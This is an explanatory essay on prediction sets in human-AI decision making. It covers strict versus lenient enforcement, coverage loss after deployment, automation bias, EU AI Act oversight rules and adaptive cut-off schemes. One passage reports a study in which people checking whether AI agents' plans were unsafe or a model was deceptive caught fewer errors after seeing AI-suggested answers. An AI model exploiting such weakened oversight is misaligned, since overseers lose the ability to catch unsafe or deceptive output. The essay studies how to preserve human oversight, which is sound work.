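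Even if the doctor recognises the melanoma, the patient's file shows only that a doctor chose psoriasis. If the hospital later checks the system by treating its doctors' diagnoses as true labels, coverage will appear to be 100%, however often the sets left out the correct disease, because every diagnosis came from a prediction set. A classifier retrained on these diagnoses would learn to classify such melanomas as psoriasis.

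*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* starts from the premise that people, not AI systems, are accountable for decisions. Under strict enforcement, a doctor can be accountable for a diagnosis that she had no power to get right. Much of that power belongs to whoever controls the classifier and the cut-off. An insurer that wanted doctors to prescribe an expensive treatment less often could keep it out of the sets by lowering its score, without having to persuade any doctors. If the treatment was right for 1% of patients, coverage would fall by at most one percentage point, and people might not notice.

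### The case for accepting the restriction

Overriding the AI can also be a mistake. A doctor who rejects a set containing the right diagnosis will misdiagnose the patient, just like a doctor restricted to a set that omits it. In the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, crowd workers who could choose answers outside the set were less accurate than those who couldn't.

Strict enforcement also lets experts correct many of the AI's errors. On the noisy photographs, the classifier's top label was wrong 15.2% of the time, but sets with 95% coverage lack the true label only 5% of the time. So for about 10% of photographs, the top label is wrong but the set contains the right one, and experts can correct about two-thirds of the classifier's errors.

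This is a good reply when crowd workers label familiar objects with a classifier that works as well as it did during calibration, but it is less convincing if any of those conditions changes.

### When coverage falls after deployment

If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, the classifier's prediction sets may leave out the correct label more often than its designer intended. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the share of sets that contained the correct label was closer to 80% than to the target of 95% in some samples of corrupted photographs.

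The table applies such a drop to the invented example used earlier to compare strict and lenient enforcement. When the set contains the true label, users are right 92% of the time under strict enforcement and 90% under lenient enforcement. When the set lacks it, users under lenient enforcement are still right 20% of the time.

| Right answers in 1,000 cases | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% | 874 | 855 + 10 = 865 |
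| Coverage of 80% | 736 | 720 + 40 = 760 |

Strict enforcement yields nine more correct answers than lenient enforcement before the drop in coverage and 24 fewer after it. The two are equal at a coverage of about 91%. To match strict users at the original coverage, lenient users had to answer correctly in 38% of the cases where the prediction set omitted the correct label. At the lower coverage, they need to do so in only 8%.

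Users of the strict system are now right 73.6% of the time, which is also worse than the 76.0% that crowd workers reached on their own. This comparison assumes that the change affects the classifier but not people's own accuracy, as might happen with a new camera that records slightly different colours. If the photographs became blurrier, people would do worse too, and they would probably correct fewer of the classifier's errors.

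If true labels arrive later, for example from biopsies, the hospital can measure the drop directly under either kind of enforcement. If they don't, lenient users' answers still give a warning, because more of them will fall outside the sets. Strict users' answers can't give this warning because they must always come from the sets.

### Rare labels, costly errors and specialists

A fault that affects only a rare disease barely changes coverage, so the calculation above would still favour strict enforcement. But every doctor who used the system would miss every patient with that disease. Doctors who could choose a diagnosis outside the set would catch some of these patients because each would judge the case independently, and this independence is more valuable when the fault is more consistent.

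The calculation also treats all errors alike. At a coverage of 95%, lenient users in the example lose 19 answers that strict users get right and rescue 10. Lenient enforcement is therefore better if a rescued answer is worth more than 1.9 lost ones. Catching a melanoma early may well be worth that much. But a doctor can also miss a melanoma by choosing a diagnosis outside a set that contained it, so a hospital would need to know which diagnoses are lost and which are rescued.

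The reply may fail for specialists even under normal conditions. By the rough estimate given earlier, forcing the clinicians in the study by Levy and colleagues to stay within their vocabulary lists would have lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points. The study tested a small group on one clerical task, but that task is closer to professional work than classifying noisy photographs is. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with domain experts such as doctors.

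### How well people notice errors when they can override

Being able to override the AI helps people little if they don't notice when it is wrong. Recent evidence suggests that a list of candidate answers can encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people recruited through Prolific. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Some groups had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, each with a short rationale, and could apparently give a different answer. The researchers put the candidates in random order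 and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from just accepting the answer it rated most likely.

The next table converts their results to right answers per 1,000 questions.

| | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Model right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues also tested a different kind of help, in which Google's Gemini model split a question into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers for people to review. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A hospital or laboratory that tracked only average accuracy would have recorded an improvement even though its staff caught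 fewer of the AI's errors.

The loss matters most where people are supposed to stop something dangerous. Groups recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans as unsafe without help, but only 81.2% when they were given candidate answers. When the only possible answers are "safe" and "unsafe", any prediction set that narrows the choice contains one label, so if a strict system wrongly offered only "safe", nobody could answer "unsafe".

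A prediction set can contain the right answer without giving people much chance of choosing it. On questions about deception where the model's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the answers people picked from the list were correct. On a set of questions about alignment and values, the figure was 16%. Choosing at random from three candidates would have done better. These questions probably misled people as well as the model, and the rationale for the wrong answer may have been persuasive.

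These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results. Also, for two of the eight collections of questions, Shi and colleagues compared people with a model that could search the web, although the model that helped those people could not. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

Specialists follow wrong suggestions too, as Spitzer and colleagues found with radiologists who could type any diagnosis.

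If people rarely catch errors when they are free to answer outside the set, strict enforcement prevents fewer corrections. But people caught more errors before they saw any candidates, so seeing the list seems to make them less likely to catch errors. Letting them answer outside the set would not bring those corrections back.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so software for labelling holiday photographs has nothing to fear from them. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

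- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, which include many medical devices. A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

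A strict set that an expert can't leave or switch off is hard to reconcile with the fourth item on the list, because the set is the system's output and she can't disregard or reverse it. A provider could argue that she overrides the AI whenever she rejects its top label for another one in the set. But she is still limited to the set, and when it contains only one label, she has no choice.

One way around the problem is to have someone other than the expert who chooses the labels oversee the system, since the Act refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" and these can be different people. A senior doctor with the power to reopen any case might be enough, provided she learned which cases to reopen. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that experts could switch off the system in extreme circumstances. This comes closer to what the Act requires, but the Act's wording is "any particular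 situation". The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also gives providers some room to argue that giving experts full freedom would do more harm than good.

Official standards may eventually settle what is enough. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

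The legally safest design would probably be a strict set that experts can override in every case. This differs from the system that did best in the crowd-worker experiment, so its accuracy would need to be tested separately.

### Ways out of the set

One compromise lets experts choose an answer outside the set if they give a reason. This improves accuracy only if they are much more likely to leave bad sets (those without the true label) than good ones. Suppose that experts who leave a bad set find the true label 60% of the time, and that those who leave a good set would have picked the true label 75% of the time had they stayed. To avoid lowering accuracy, experts must then leave at least five bad sets for every four good ones. At 95% coverage, good sets outnumber bad ones 19 to one, so experts must be about 24 times as likely to leave a bad set as a good one. At 80% coverage, they need to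 be only five times as likely.

The clinicians with vocabulary lists left good lists about 4% of the time and bad ones at least half the time, so they were at least twelve times as likely to leave a bad list. Asking for a reason might raise this ratio by discouraging clinicians from leaving a list casually, though a busy doctor might also stay with a bad list to avoid typing. The reasons would also provide a record of disagreement, which strict enforcement lacks. The crowd-worker experiment tested a simple version of this design by offering an "Other" option. A weaker version would make the expert choose from the set but let her tick a box to report that the right answer is missing, which would record the problem but not correct the error.

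A hospital could also give experts the full list of answers in a random sample of cases and check how often they choose one outside the set they would have seen. Suppose it does this for one case in twenty, and the share of answers outside the set rises from 12% to 24% when the classifier gets worse. With 100 audited cases, the hospital would notice the change about nine times in ten. At 50 cases a day, collecting them would take 40 days. If coverage had fallen from 95% to 80%, the sets would have omitted the true label in about 300 more cases during that time. The audit also lowers overall accuracy for as long as it runs, because experts lose the benefit of the sets in the sampled cases. If that benefit is 11 percentage points, the overall loss is about half a point.

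Random audits are poor at finding faults with rare labels. If a disease affects 1% of patients and 5% of cases are audited, only one in 2,000 cases will be an audited patient who has it. An escape option would do much better, since doctors who recognised the disease in three-quarters of the 20 patients who had it could report it 15 times in the same 2,000 cases. The crowd-worker experiment mixed full lists in with shorter ones to measure accuracy at each set size, not to audit the classifier.

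A system could also show the full list whenever a case looks unlike the calibration data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases come from a new scanner, and on these an expert restricted to the prediction set is right 40% of the time, compared with 70% with the full list. A detector flags 70 of them, along with 45 of the 900 ordinary cases, where the full list lowers accuracy from 87% to 76%. Showing the full list in the flagged cases gains 21 right answers and loses about five. This benefit depends on the detector flagging cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. Replacing empty sets with the full list, as in the crowd-worker experiment, helps only when the classifier gives every label a low score.

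Finally, the expert could record an answer before the set appears. This preserves her unaided judgement in every case and shows how often the set excludes her answer, but the system no longer saves her the work of considering the full list. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for people's judgement first to preserve their corrections, and cite earlier research on making people think before they see advice. Recording an answer doesn't correct an error by itself, so the designer also has to decide what the system does with it.

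### Letting the person's answer shape the set

In 2025, Noorani and colleagues published a scheme that uses the person's own shortlist to build the set. It applies one cut-off to labels on the shortlist and another to all other labels.

Suppose the classifier scores a photograph 0.50 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat", 0.15 for "bear" and 0.05 for "elephant", and the person lists "cat" and "elephant". The AI keeps a listed label if it scores at least 0.10 and adds an unlisted one if it scores at least 0.40. It therefore keeps "cat", removes "elephant" and adds "dog". It leaves out "bear", which it would have kept if the person had listed it.

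The designer sets the two cut-offs by splitting the calibration cases into those where the person listed the true label and those where the person missed it. The first group determines the cut-off for removing labels, and the second determines the cut-off for adding them. Each works like an ordinary conformal cut-off within its own group. If new cases and people's lists are exchangeable with those used for calibration, then when the person has listed the true label, the AI removes it no more often than the harm limit allows, and when the person has missed it, the AI adds it at least as often as the designer requires.

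In one test, Noorani and colleagues used photographs at the highest noise level and took the most common answer from several people as a list of one. That answer was right 72.5% of the time. They set the harm limit at 5% and required the AI to add 70% of the missing true labels. The expected coverage is therefore:

**0.725 × 0.95 + 0.275 × 0.70 = 88%**

The measured coverage was 88.2% with an average of 1.36 labels per set, compared with 1.48 for the AI alone at the same coverage. The harm limit applies only to cases where the list included the correct answer, so with a 5% limit, the AI removes a correct answer in at most about 3.6% of all cases here.

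A designer who finds any such harm unacceptable can set the harm limit to zero. The AI then never removes a label the expert has listed, though the sets get longer. Strict enforcement can still keep her from choosing an answer that occurs to her later.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change while the cut-offs stay fixed. People may also change how they list labels once they learn what the AI is good at. Noorani and colleagues therefore offer a version that adjusts a cut-off after each case. With a harm limit of 5% and an illustrative step size of 0.05, the cut-off for removal loosens by 0.0475 each time the system removes a true label the person listed, and tightens by 0.0025 each time it keeps one. One error offsets nineteen successes, which pulls the error rate towards 5%. This version's guarantee needs no assumptions about the cases or the people, but it covers only the long-run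 average. With this step size, the error rate is certain to be within about two percentage points of the limit only after 1,000 cases in which the person listed the true label. If conditions change suddenly and the cut-off has to loosen by 0.2, the system will first remove the correct label for at least five patients. The system also needs the true label after every case.

When Noorani and colleagues changed the noise level or the length of people's lists partway through a test, fixed cut-offs drifted from their targets, while adjusted cut-offs stayed close to them. The researchers built the lists from recorded or simulated answers, so nobody reacted to the AI's sets.

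The 2026 extension to several rounds involved people who could react. The designer chooses what counts as harm. For example, it could be dropping the true label whenever the person's latest list contains it, or only when the person has insisted on it for two rounds. After each conversation, the system receives the true answer and adjusts its cut-offs. The harm limit now applies to the share of harmful conversations among all conversations, not only among those in which the person was right.

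In the experiment, 50 people recruited through Prolific each counted shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second and gave a range of three numbers. An AI with a noisier version of the image then showed its own set. After another half-second look, people revised their range, saw a second set from the AI and gave a final range. They could keep numbers that the AI had left out.

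With one version of the system, people whose first range contained the right number abandoned that number 35.3% of the time when the AI's set omitted it, compared with 5.1% when the set included it. With another version, people whose first range was wrong found the right number 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4% when it didn't. The AI may have omitted the right number mostly on harder images, where people were less sure of themselves, so its sets may not explain the whole difference. But even when the AI's set omitted their correct number, people kept it almost two-thirds of the time, which they couldn't have done if they had been required to answer from the set.
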